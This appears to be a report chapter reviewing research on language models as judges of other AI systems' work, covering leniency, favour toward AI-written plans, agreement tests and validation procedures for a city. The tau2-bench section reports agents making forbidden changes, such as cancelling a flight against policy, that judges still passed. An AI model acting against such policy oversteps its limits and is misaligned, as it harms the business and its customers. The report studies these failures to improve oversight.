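The clearest evidence that LLM judges are lenient comes from customer service. In tau2-bench, an AI agent talks to a simulated customer of an airline or a shop and can change bookings and orders in a database. The benchmark's answer key lists the changes the agent should have made. A company using such agents has no answer key, so it might ask an LLM judge to read the conversations instead.

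*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compared a language model's verdicts with an answer key on 2,160 conversations. The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, saw the conversation and the agent's actions but not the key. It gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it judged a conversation twice, but it agreed with the key only 56.2% of the time. In nearly all the disagreements, the judge passed a conversation that failed under the key. It passed 92.3% of all the conversations that failed under the key.

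The key can be wrong too, so Im and a colleague labelled 120 of the conversations without seeing the key. They agreed with the key on whether the agent had handled the request correctly an estimated 82% of the time, and with the judge 58% of the time. By their labels, the judge wrongly passed about 40% of all conversations and wrongly failed about 2%.

In one case, a customer asked to cancel a flight that the airline's policy did not allow the agent to cancel. The agent cancelled it anyway, the conversation ended politely, and the judge passed it. The 120 conversations included 11 in which the agent made a forbidden change like this. They also included 55 that the two people considered correct in every respect. Im tried giving the judges the policy document and using a stronger model:

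| Judge | Forbidden changes it passed (of 11) | Correct conversations it failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |

The policy made no real difference to the weaker model, and it led the stronger one to judge almost everything suspect. Reference material is therefore not a reliable fix if the judge must still work out how a long document applies to the case.

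A single fact from the answer key, whether the task called for a change to the database, was more useful than the policy. Im also used a simple rule that compares this fact with whether the agent made a change. The rule caught all 11 forbidden changes, but it was almost certain to, because Im defined those cases partly by the agent making a change the task didn't call for. Better evidence is that the rule agreed with the two people on 77% of all conversations, compared with 74% for GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy, though that difference could easily be chance. The city could try something similar by giving its judge each hall's real capacity and the number of volunteers instead of 80 pages of official guidance.

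Even with a detailed marking scheme, a language model's marks can differ from those of experts. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, tested three language models on the exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. The written part asks for a legal judgment on an invented case. The official examiners marked the models' answers, and none passed. GPT-4o also marked them, using eight criteria taken from the examiners' own documents, and its marks often differed from theirs.

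Up to 30 of the 100 points were for citing laws that exist and apply to the case. As Karp and colleagues describe it, GPT-4o received the criteria and the answer but no copy of the law, so it would have had to check the citations from memory. The test had only three candidates and used a judge that is now old, so it provides little evidence of how well a current model would mark the exam if given the text of the law.

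Language models can also score more harshly than people. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the students' proposals 0.83 points lower on average than the human panel did. The organisers can correct a constant error like that by adding 0.83 to every score, but to measure the error they need people to score some of the same work.

### Do AI judges favour AI-written plans?

Physics proposals are closer to the city's task than customer service is. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, 2026) used eight research projects, on topics such as gravitational waves and radio galaxies. An expert wrote the title, background and goal of each. A graduate student or postdoc who worked on the topic then wrote a one-page plan for carrying out the project, as did the mid-2025 versions of ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. That made 32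 plans, 8 by people and 24 by AI.

All the plans followed the same template, with at most five steps and a time estimate for each. ChatGPT corrected typos and grammar in the human plans so that mistakes wouldn't reveal that a person had written them. Four physicists and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5, then scored every plan from 1 to 5 on clarity, methods, resources and feasibility. They also guessed whether a person or an AI had written each plan.

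| Reviewer | AI-written plans | Human-written plans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four physicists | 3.51 | 3.52 | −0.01 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.47 | 3.59 | 0.88 |
| ChatGPT Pro 5.5 | 4.41 | 3.47 | 0.94 |

The physicists and the models gave the human plans almost the same scores, so they disagreed only about the AI plans. The models preferred the AI plans most strongly on clarity and resources, by about 1.2 points, and by roughly half that on methods and feasibility. They preferred the AI plan on all eight projects, while the physicists preferred the human plan on five. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also preferred the AI plans, but by only 0.52 points.

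The models did not favour their own company's writing. Both gave their highest scores to ChatGPT's plans, which the physicists scored lowest. With eight plans from each author, this could be chance, but it means the problem may affect the city even if it is only choosing between two AI systems, because a judge that favours a certain style could give higher scores to the system that uses it more.

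In the paper's table, the human reviewers, all physicists, recognised 79% of the AI plans and 72% of the human ones, with individual scores ranging from 59% to 88%. The two AI reviewers got all 32 right. The abstract mistakenly gives the human reviewers' accuracy as 100%.

Liu and colleagues call the difference in scores a pro-AI bias. It may well be one, but we can't tell from the scores alone whether the models overrated the AI plans or the physicists underrated them. The rubric gives top marks for a clear sequence of steps and for precise lists of data and software, which language models readily produce. A judge applying the rubric literally might be right to give the AI plans a 5 for clarity. But the physicists complained that some of these plans listed irrelevant or nonsensical tools, which would be a good reason to mark them down.

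The physicists are not an ideal standard either. All four were co-authors of the paper, they often disagreed with one another, and they weren't necessarily experts on each topic. They also guessed who had written each plan before scoring it, so any who distrusted AI could have given lower scores to plans they thought it had written. When one AI reviewer scored the plans before guessing, it still preferred the AI plans, but the researchers did not try this order with the physicists. Specialists could settle part of the question by checking whether each plan's data exist and its methods would work. Carrying out a few plans would settle more of it.

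Liu and colleagues also report that the AI plans' advantage was largest where the human plan was weakest, with a correlation of −0.95. Much of that correlation comes from how the advantage is calculated. It is the AI plans' average score minus the human plan's score, so a low score for the human plan increases it.

Chen and colleagues looked for the same preference in work that people had written with AI help. Thirty-five student teams each wrote and then revised a proposal, producing 70 proposals, 36 of them by teams that used AI. Human reviewers gave both groups an average score of 3.605, while GPT-4.1 gave the AI-assisted proposals 3.90 and the others 3.76.

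This difference (0.13 points before rounding) is about a seventh of the one in the physics study, perhaps because people had more influence on the text. It's also much less certain. The two groups of teams worked on the same research question in only 1 of 20 cases, so GPT-4.1 may have scored proposals on some questions higher regardless of who wrote them. The test of whether its preference differed from the human reviewers' gave a p-value of 0.059, and it treated a team's first and revised proposals as independent. The study is consistent with a mild preference for AI-assisted writing but wouldn't be convincing evidence without the physics result.

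### Consistent judges and judges that agree

Consistency is as weak a sign of accuracy in models as it is in people, because a judge that mistakes politeness for success on tau2-bench will make that mistake every time. Qwen 3 8B, the most position-biased of the 21 judges, also repeated its verdicts more often than any other judge tested for consistency. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) found that, of two small models, the one that repeated its score more often (97.3% of the time, compared with 92.3%) agreed less with human ratings.

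Using several different models as judges seems better than relying on one, because they might make different mistakes. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), judges agreed with themselves 86% of the time but with each other only 76% of the time, so replacing the judge changed more verdicts than rerunning the same one. Using three judges with three versions of the prompt also halved the standard error on the safety benchmark described earlier. But in the physics study, the average of the two AI reviewers' scores still favours the AI plans by 0.91 points, because both reviewers scored those plans higher.

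Judges can also come to agree more without becoming more accurate. Han and Kim tested whether a rubric could be improved without asking any experts. They split each rubric into short clauses, had five models apply them, and found the clauses on which the models disagreed most. One of the five, Claude Opus 5.5, then rewrote those clauses more clearly, adding examples where it could. For comparison, it rewrote an equal number of other clauses in the same way.

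On a set of news summaries, rewriting the disputed clauses raised agreement among the model judges, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, from 0.577 to 0.646. Rewriting the other clauses left it at 0.572, so the method did find the wording that divided the models. But the judges' agreement with human experts barely changed, from 0.501 to 0.494 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. The 95% interval for the change runs from −0.037 to 0.021, so agreement with experts could have improved or declined slightly. On medical conversations and chatbot dialogues, neither kind of agreement clearly changed.

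This probably happened because the model doing the rewriting had to choose a meaning for each unclear clause without knowing which one the experts intended. For example, a model might change "protects vulnerable residents" in a heat-plan rubric to "includes a telephone list of residents over 75". All five judges would then agree, even if the planners had also been thinking of building workers. The models' disagreement is still useful for finding unclear clauses, but a planner should decide what those clauses mean.

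### Where judges do well

Language models judge much better when there is something definite to check. On JudgeBench, Norman and colleagues found a kappa of 0.875 between Claude Opus 4.6 and the correct answers. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compared LLM judges with five experts on three narrowly defined labels. The kappas were between 0.77 and 0.84, within the range for pairs of experts.

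On MT-Bench, where the labels record which answer people preferred, the highest kappa was only 0.51, but people don't agree much on these conversations either. Haldar and Hockenmaier measured agreement on part of the same collection using Krippendorff's alpha and found 0.478 between two people and 0.426 between a person and Qwen 3.

The judge with the kappa of 0.51 also agreed with people 84.9% of the time. The percentage is higher partly because it includes agreement by chance, as Norman and colleagues say, but chance can't explain the whole gap. With three equally common verdicts, 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.77. The percentage also leaves out the pairs that people called ties, and the kappa apparently doesn't, so the judges are probably bad at recognising when people see no difference.

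Research proposals give judges less to check. On the students' proposals, the models came closest to the human panel on clarity and detail, and most of them were further from it on novelty and feasibility. GPT-4.1's scores were 0.48 points from the panel's average, closer than the typical human reviewer's, which were 0.57 points away. But its scores had a correlation of only 0.42 with the panel's, compared with 0.58 for the human reviewers. (Each reviewer's own scores count towards the panel's average, so the human figures are slightly flattering.)

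Most proposals score between 3 and 4, so a judge that always answers 3.5 is rarely far off, even though it doesn't tell good proposals from bad ones. Qwen 2.5 72B came close to doing this. Its scores were 0.58 points from the panel's, about as close as a person's, but its rankings of proposals on the same question had a correlation of just 0.07 with the panel's. Scoring near the average doesn't help on TASTE, where judges have to say which of two safety proposals is better, and even the best model did only slightly better than guessing.

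## Deciding whether a language model can stand in for the panel

A language model's errors don't rule it out as a judge, because experts make mistakes too. Evaluators usually test whether a model agrees with experts about as well as the experts agree with each other.

Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, did this for a Scale AI benchmark of 1,100 questions in law and finance. A professional wrote each question, along with 10 to 30 yes-or-no criteria for a good answer. For 101 of the questions, two experts and three language models decided which criteria the answers of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 met:

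| Judge | Average kappa with the experts | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |
| The other expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |

GPT-4.1 and o4-mini come out slightly ahead of the human expert on kappa and slightly behind on F1, so they did about equally well. Akyürek and colleagues chose o4-mini for the benchmark because it was cheaper. (GDPval's automated grader, by contrast, fell five points short of the experts' agreement.)

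### Why matching the experts is a low bar

In the noise audit, a single planner's scores had a reliability of 0.42, which means that two planners' scores have a correlation of about 0.42. Since no correlation with a score can exceed the square root of its reliability, even a perfect judge would have a correlation of only √0.42, or 0.65, with one planner. For any judge whose errors are unrelated to the planner's,

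$$\text{correlation with a planner} = \text{correlation with quality} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}}$$

"Quality" here means whatever the planners agree on, including their shared biases. The formula gives these benchmarks:

| Judge's correlation with one planner | Judge's correlation with quality | As good as |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 0.65 | One planner |
| 0.54 | 0.83 | The average of three planners |
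| 0.59 | 0.90 | The average of six planners |
| 0.65 | 1.00 | A perfect judge |

A judge that agrees with planners as closely as they agree with each other is therefore about as good as one planner, and it needs to do much better to replace six. With 100 plans, the margin of error on a correlation of 0.59 is about ±0.13, so the city could hardly tell a judge as good as six planners from one as good as two. Comparing the judge with the average of several planners makes the difference easier to detect.

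Kappa behaves roughly like a correlation when raters pass similar shares of items, so a perfect judge would have had a kappa of about 0.77 with PRBench's experts. The best models reached about 0.60.

A language model can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other without being a better judge than they are. Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, used GPT-5.5 to compare research reports written by an AI system. To check its judgments, they recruited 50 people with graduate degrees and relevant expertise and had each person compare one of ten pairs of reports, giving five human verdicts per pair. GPT-5.5 agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time.

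Suppose each expert has a 70% chance of choosing the report that most experts would prefer. Two experts agree when both choose it or neither does, so they agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A language model that always chose the preferred report would agree with an expert 70% of the time. On these assumptions, a model that predicts expert opinion very well would agree with experts about ten points more often than they agree with each other, so a lead of that size isn't evidence that the model judges reports better than the experts do.

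The lead is also uncertain. The 95% interval for the 68% runs from 54% to 80%, which includes the 58% that a judge no better than one expert would score. GPT-5.5 matched the majority on 8 of the 10 pairs, but a judge no better than one expert would match at least 8 nearly a quarter of the time.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a statistical test of whether a model can replace a human rater. It needs at least three people's ratings, and they suggest 50 to 100 items. The city would run it like this:

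1. Set one planner aside. For each plan, measure how far that planner's score is from the other planners' scores, and how far the model's score is from those same scores.
2. Count the plans on which the model is at least as close as the planner, and the plans on which the planner is at least as close as the model. Ties count for both.
3. Use a paired t-test to check whether the model's share of plans is higher than the planner's share minus a margin. The margin allows for the model being cheaper.
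4. Repeat this for every planner, and correct for having run several tests.
5. Accept the model if it wins against at least half of the planners.

For example, three planners score a plan 2, 3 and 4, and the model scores it 3. When the organisers set aside the planner who gave the 2, the remaining scores are 3 and 4. The root-mean-square distance from those scores is 1.58 for the excluded planner's score and 0.71 for the model's, so the model is closer on this plan.

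Calderon and colleagues use a margin of 0.2 when the people are experts and 0.1 when they are crowd workers, because experts cost more. With a margin of 0.2, if the planner is at least as close on 70 of 100 plans and the model on 68, the model still wins (p is about 0.01). A margin that wide may be fine for sorting essays, but a city that cares more about bad plans than about planners' fees should choose a smaller one in advance.

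On nine of the ten datasets, at least one of the six models passed with some form of prompting. But results varied a lot between criteria. On pictures of skin lesions, every model tested passed on colour features, but the models struggled with shape features such as asymmetry. The city should therefore test each criterion separately, since a model may be good at checking staffing but bad at judging outreach.

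The test by Calderon and colleagues uses the panel's collective opinion as its standard. They prove that the ideal judge under this test copies the panel's average score, or its majority verdict if the ratings are categories. A model would therefore do worse on the test if it reported a fatal flaw that all the planners had missed.

The test can also favor a model that keeps its scores near the average. With the variances from the noise audit, a judge that gave every plan the overall average score would be closer to the other planners' scores than the planner it was compared with on about 54% of plans. It would usually pass with 100 plans and a margin of 0.2, even though its scores don't distinguish between plans. Something similar seems to have happened on a set of news summaries. Mistral-v3's scores had the lowest correlation with people's (0.12), but it had the highest average chance of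 being at least as close as a human rater (62%). Calderon and colleagues attribute the anomaly partly to unbalanced scores and suggest a modification for such cases.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) measures agreement in a way that should catch this judge. The test draws plans at random, takes three human scores for each, and replaces one of the three with the model's. It then compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after the replacement, and repeats the process hundreds of times. The model passes if, in at least 95% of the repetitions, alpha falls by less than a tenth of the human disagreement (1 minus alpha).

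The planners' alpha in the noise audit would be about 0.40, so the model could lower it by up to 0.06 and still pass. The judge that always gives the average score would lower it by about 0.20 and fail. The procedure also doesn't need the same people to rate everything, which suits a city whose planners each read different plans.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 95 if each model used its best prompt. About 100 items were often enough. One of the datasets consists of labelled photographs and has a separate answer key. On that dataset, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is encouraging, although labelling a photograph is a much easier task to define than judging a heat plan.

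The paper advises against using the test when human alpha is below 0.2, because the allowed loss grows as people disagree more. In its simulations, even a judge that answered at random began to pass when alpha was below 0.1. A pass is evidence that the model can replace one rater, but not that it can replace the average of six.

### When several ratings are acceptable

These tests assume that each planner's single score records what the planner thinks, but a planner who finds both 3 and 4 acceptable has to choose one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that this forced choice can lead evaluators to pick the wrong model as the judge.

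Suppose planners have to pass or fail 100 plans. Sixty are clear, but the planners would accept either verdict on the other 40. They fail all 40 out of caution. Judge A gets every clear plan right and passes the 40 unclear ones. Judge B gets 15 of the clear plans wrong but fails the 40 unclear ones, as the planners did.

| Judge | Agreement with the planners' forced choices | Verdicts the planners would reject |
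|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0 |
| B | 85% | 15 |

B scores 25 points higher on the usual comparison, even though only B gave verdicts that the planners think are wrong. Adding planners wouldn't help if they all resolve unclear cases the same way.

Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial models as judges of whether online comments were toxic. They selected one judge using the usual validation method and another using a method that allowed for several acceptable ratings. The first judge performed 34% worse than the second.

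Their remedy is to ask raters for every option they consider reasonable. A planner could tick both 3 and 4, and the judge would get the same instruction. For pass-or-fail questions, a "maybe" option works just as well if raters know to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. If the city has already collected forced-choice ratings, it can ask some planners to answer in both formats and estimate how often a "fail" meant "either".

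Planners who tick almost every score would make any judge look good, so the organisers should check how many scores people tick.

### Correcting the judge's pass rate

A judge with known error rates can still be useful for estimating how many plans are good enough. Suppose it passes 60% of all plans. On a sample that the panel has also read, it passes 90% of the plans that the panel passes and 30% of those that the panel fails. If the panel would pass a share $p$ of all plans, then

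$$0.60 = 0.90p + 0.30(1-p)$$

and therefore

$$p = \frac{0.60 - 0.30}{0.90 - 0.30} = 0.50$$

The corrected pass rate is 50%. Nobody knows which plans the judge got wrong, so the correction helps the city compare systems but not choose a plan.

The two error rates are estimates as well. If the panel read 200 plans and passed half of them, the corrected figure has a margin of error of about ±10 points, even if the judge rated thousands of plans. If those 200 plans were a random sample, the city would do better to use the panel's own pass rate, which has a margin of only ±7 points. The correction is more useful when the sample isn't random, for example because the organisers included extra bad plans.

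The correction can also go wrong if the judge's error rates differ between the two AI systems. Suppose the panel would pass half of each system's plans. The judge passes 90% of the good plans from both systems, but 30% of the first system's bad plans and 50% of the second's. It then passes 70% of the second system's plans overall. Correcting that figure with the first system's error rates gives 67%, so the second system appears to lead by 17 points when the panel would pass both equally often. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also uses a judge's rates of true and false passes, and an extension of its method lets the judge's performance vary between groups of outputs. The city should at least estimate the rates separately for each system.

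### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* makes better use of a random sample. The judge scores every plan, the panel scores a few, and the organisers adjust the judge's average by the typical gap between the two:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{judge's average on all plans} + \text{average of (panel's score} - \text{judge's score) on the sample}$$

If the judge gives 2,000 plans an average score of 3.6, and the panel scores a random 100 of them an average of 0.4 points lower than the judge does, the estimate of the panel's average for all 2,000 is 3.2. This correction works even if the judge is far too generous. The more the gap between judge and panel varies from plan to plan, the more plans the panel must score to get a precise estimate.

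A refined version gives the judge less weight when its scores correlate weakly with the panel's. With unlimited judge scores, the share of expert ratings this version saves is the square of that correlation. GPT-4.1's scores for the students' research proposals correlated at 0.42 with the panel's, which would save about 18% of the expert ratings. A judge would need a correlation of 0.71 to save half.

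Even the perfect judge would save the city only 42% of its ratings if one planner scored each plan in the sample. This is because the city doesn't know that the judge is perfect and has to check it against planners' noisy scores.

Florian Dorner and colleagues proved in 2025 that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no such correction can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half. The savings in their experiments were even smaller. This limit applies most often to the newest models, which may well be better than any available judge.

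Both corrections estimate what the panel would have said, including its mistakes. If the planners rate every long plan half a point too high and the judge doesn't, prediction-powered inference will add the half point back. Guerdan and colleagues raise a similar concern about forced choices, since a correction based on misleading human ratings will reproduce them very precisely.

### RAND's cheap graders

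Cost is the best argument for using a judge anyway. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a study from the research organisation RAND, compared five ways of having a language model grade open-ended work. The simplest, which gives the model one rubric and asks for a score, generally worked best. The table shows how far GPT-4.1's scores were from the experts' on average, as a percentage of each scale:

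| Work | GPT-4.1 with one rubric | Nonexperts |
|---|---|---|
| School students' persuasive essays | 13.4% | 15.9% |
| Answers about specialised biology | 12.0% | 18.7% |
| Replies to harmful requests | 9.8% | Not tested |
| Attempts by AI agents to order DNA | 3.8% | Not tested |

Each nonexpert took about five hours to grade 47 essays, at a cost of $300. GPT-4.1 graded them in 10 seconds for $0.19. For the 48 biology answers, each nonexpert took four hours, at a cost of $240, while GPT-4.1 took 16 seconds and cost $0.16. Even at the rates of an online crowd-work platform, people would cost at least 400 times as much as the model.

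The nonexperts were three administrative assistants for the essays and three research assistants for the biology, so the study doesn't show that the model can replace experts. The model's advantage on the essays was statistically significant. After Dev and colleagues adjusted for differences between graders, its advantage on the biology answers shrank to 1.5 points and could be due to chance. A small average error also doesn't prove that the model can rank the work. The models are from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better.

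The more elaborate methods often increased error. Having a language model rewrite the rubric raised GPT-4.1's error on replies to harmful requests from 9.8% to 43.6%, and automatically optimising the prompt raised it to 46.9%. Dev and colleagues suspect that the optimised prompts fitted the artificial examples used to develop them. So the city should start with the planners' own rubric and add complexity only if doing so improves results on plans that weren't used for tuning.

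### A procedure for the city

The organisers should first count the plans. A reasonable validation of a language model judge needs about 300 ratings, with three independent planners each rating about 100 plans. If the city has only 120 plans, planners can rate every one twice with 240 ratings, which is less work than the validation. A model judge becomes worthwhile when the city has thousands of plans or expects to use the same judge for years.

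If there are enough plans, the organisers should validate the exact judge they will use, including the model version, prompt and rubric, for the exact decision it will inform. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, offer 45 questions for documenting a judge, and warn that people often assume an earlier study has already validated it for their purpose. When comparing two systems, the main check is whether the judge's scores differ from the planners' by the same amount for both. With 50 plans from each system, the margin of error on that comparison would be around 0.3 points. The check could therefore detect a bias as large as the AI reviewers' 0.9-point preference for AI-written physics plans, but could miss a small one.

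If the judge will apply a pass mark, the organisers should separately count the bad plans it passes. If the judge fails all 60 plans in a sample of unacceptable ones, the city can be 95% confident that it would pass fewer than 5% of similar plans. A random sample may contain only a few bad plans, so the organisers will probably have to add some deliberately damaged ones. They should leave these out when they estimate average scores. RAND's *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) generates stress tests for a particular model and rubric. If the organisers change the prompt after seeing the results, they need new plans for the final test.

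The organisers should repeat the validation, at least on a smaller scale, whenever the model, prompt or rubric changes, when a new system starts writing the plans, or when the city asks for a different kind of plan. Companies sometimes update their models without notice, so it is also worth having the judge rescore 20 old plans every month. Planners can keep reading one in 20 new plans, chosen at random. This takes little time, reveals gradual changes, and provides the sample for prediction-powered inference.

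*EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of executive decisions, relied on human experts because its authors consider them the best judges of open-ended work. Its authors acknowledge that newer models are difficult to add once the original experts are no longer available. A language model could fill in, but somebody would still have to check that it can judge the newer models' work. The city should book the planners for this check in advance.

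If the planners' alpha is below 0.2, the organisers should find out why before testing any model as a judge. If the planners disagree about whom the plan should protect first, a model can't settle that for them. The city should also keep planners on any decision where wrongly accepting a plan could kill people.

The planners should also make the final choice. Having six planners read the five remaining plans takes 30 readings, a tenth of what the city would need to validate a language model judge for that choice.
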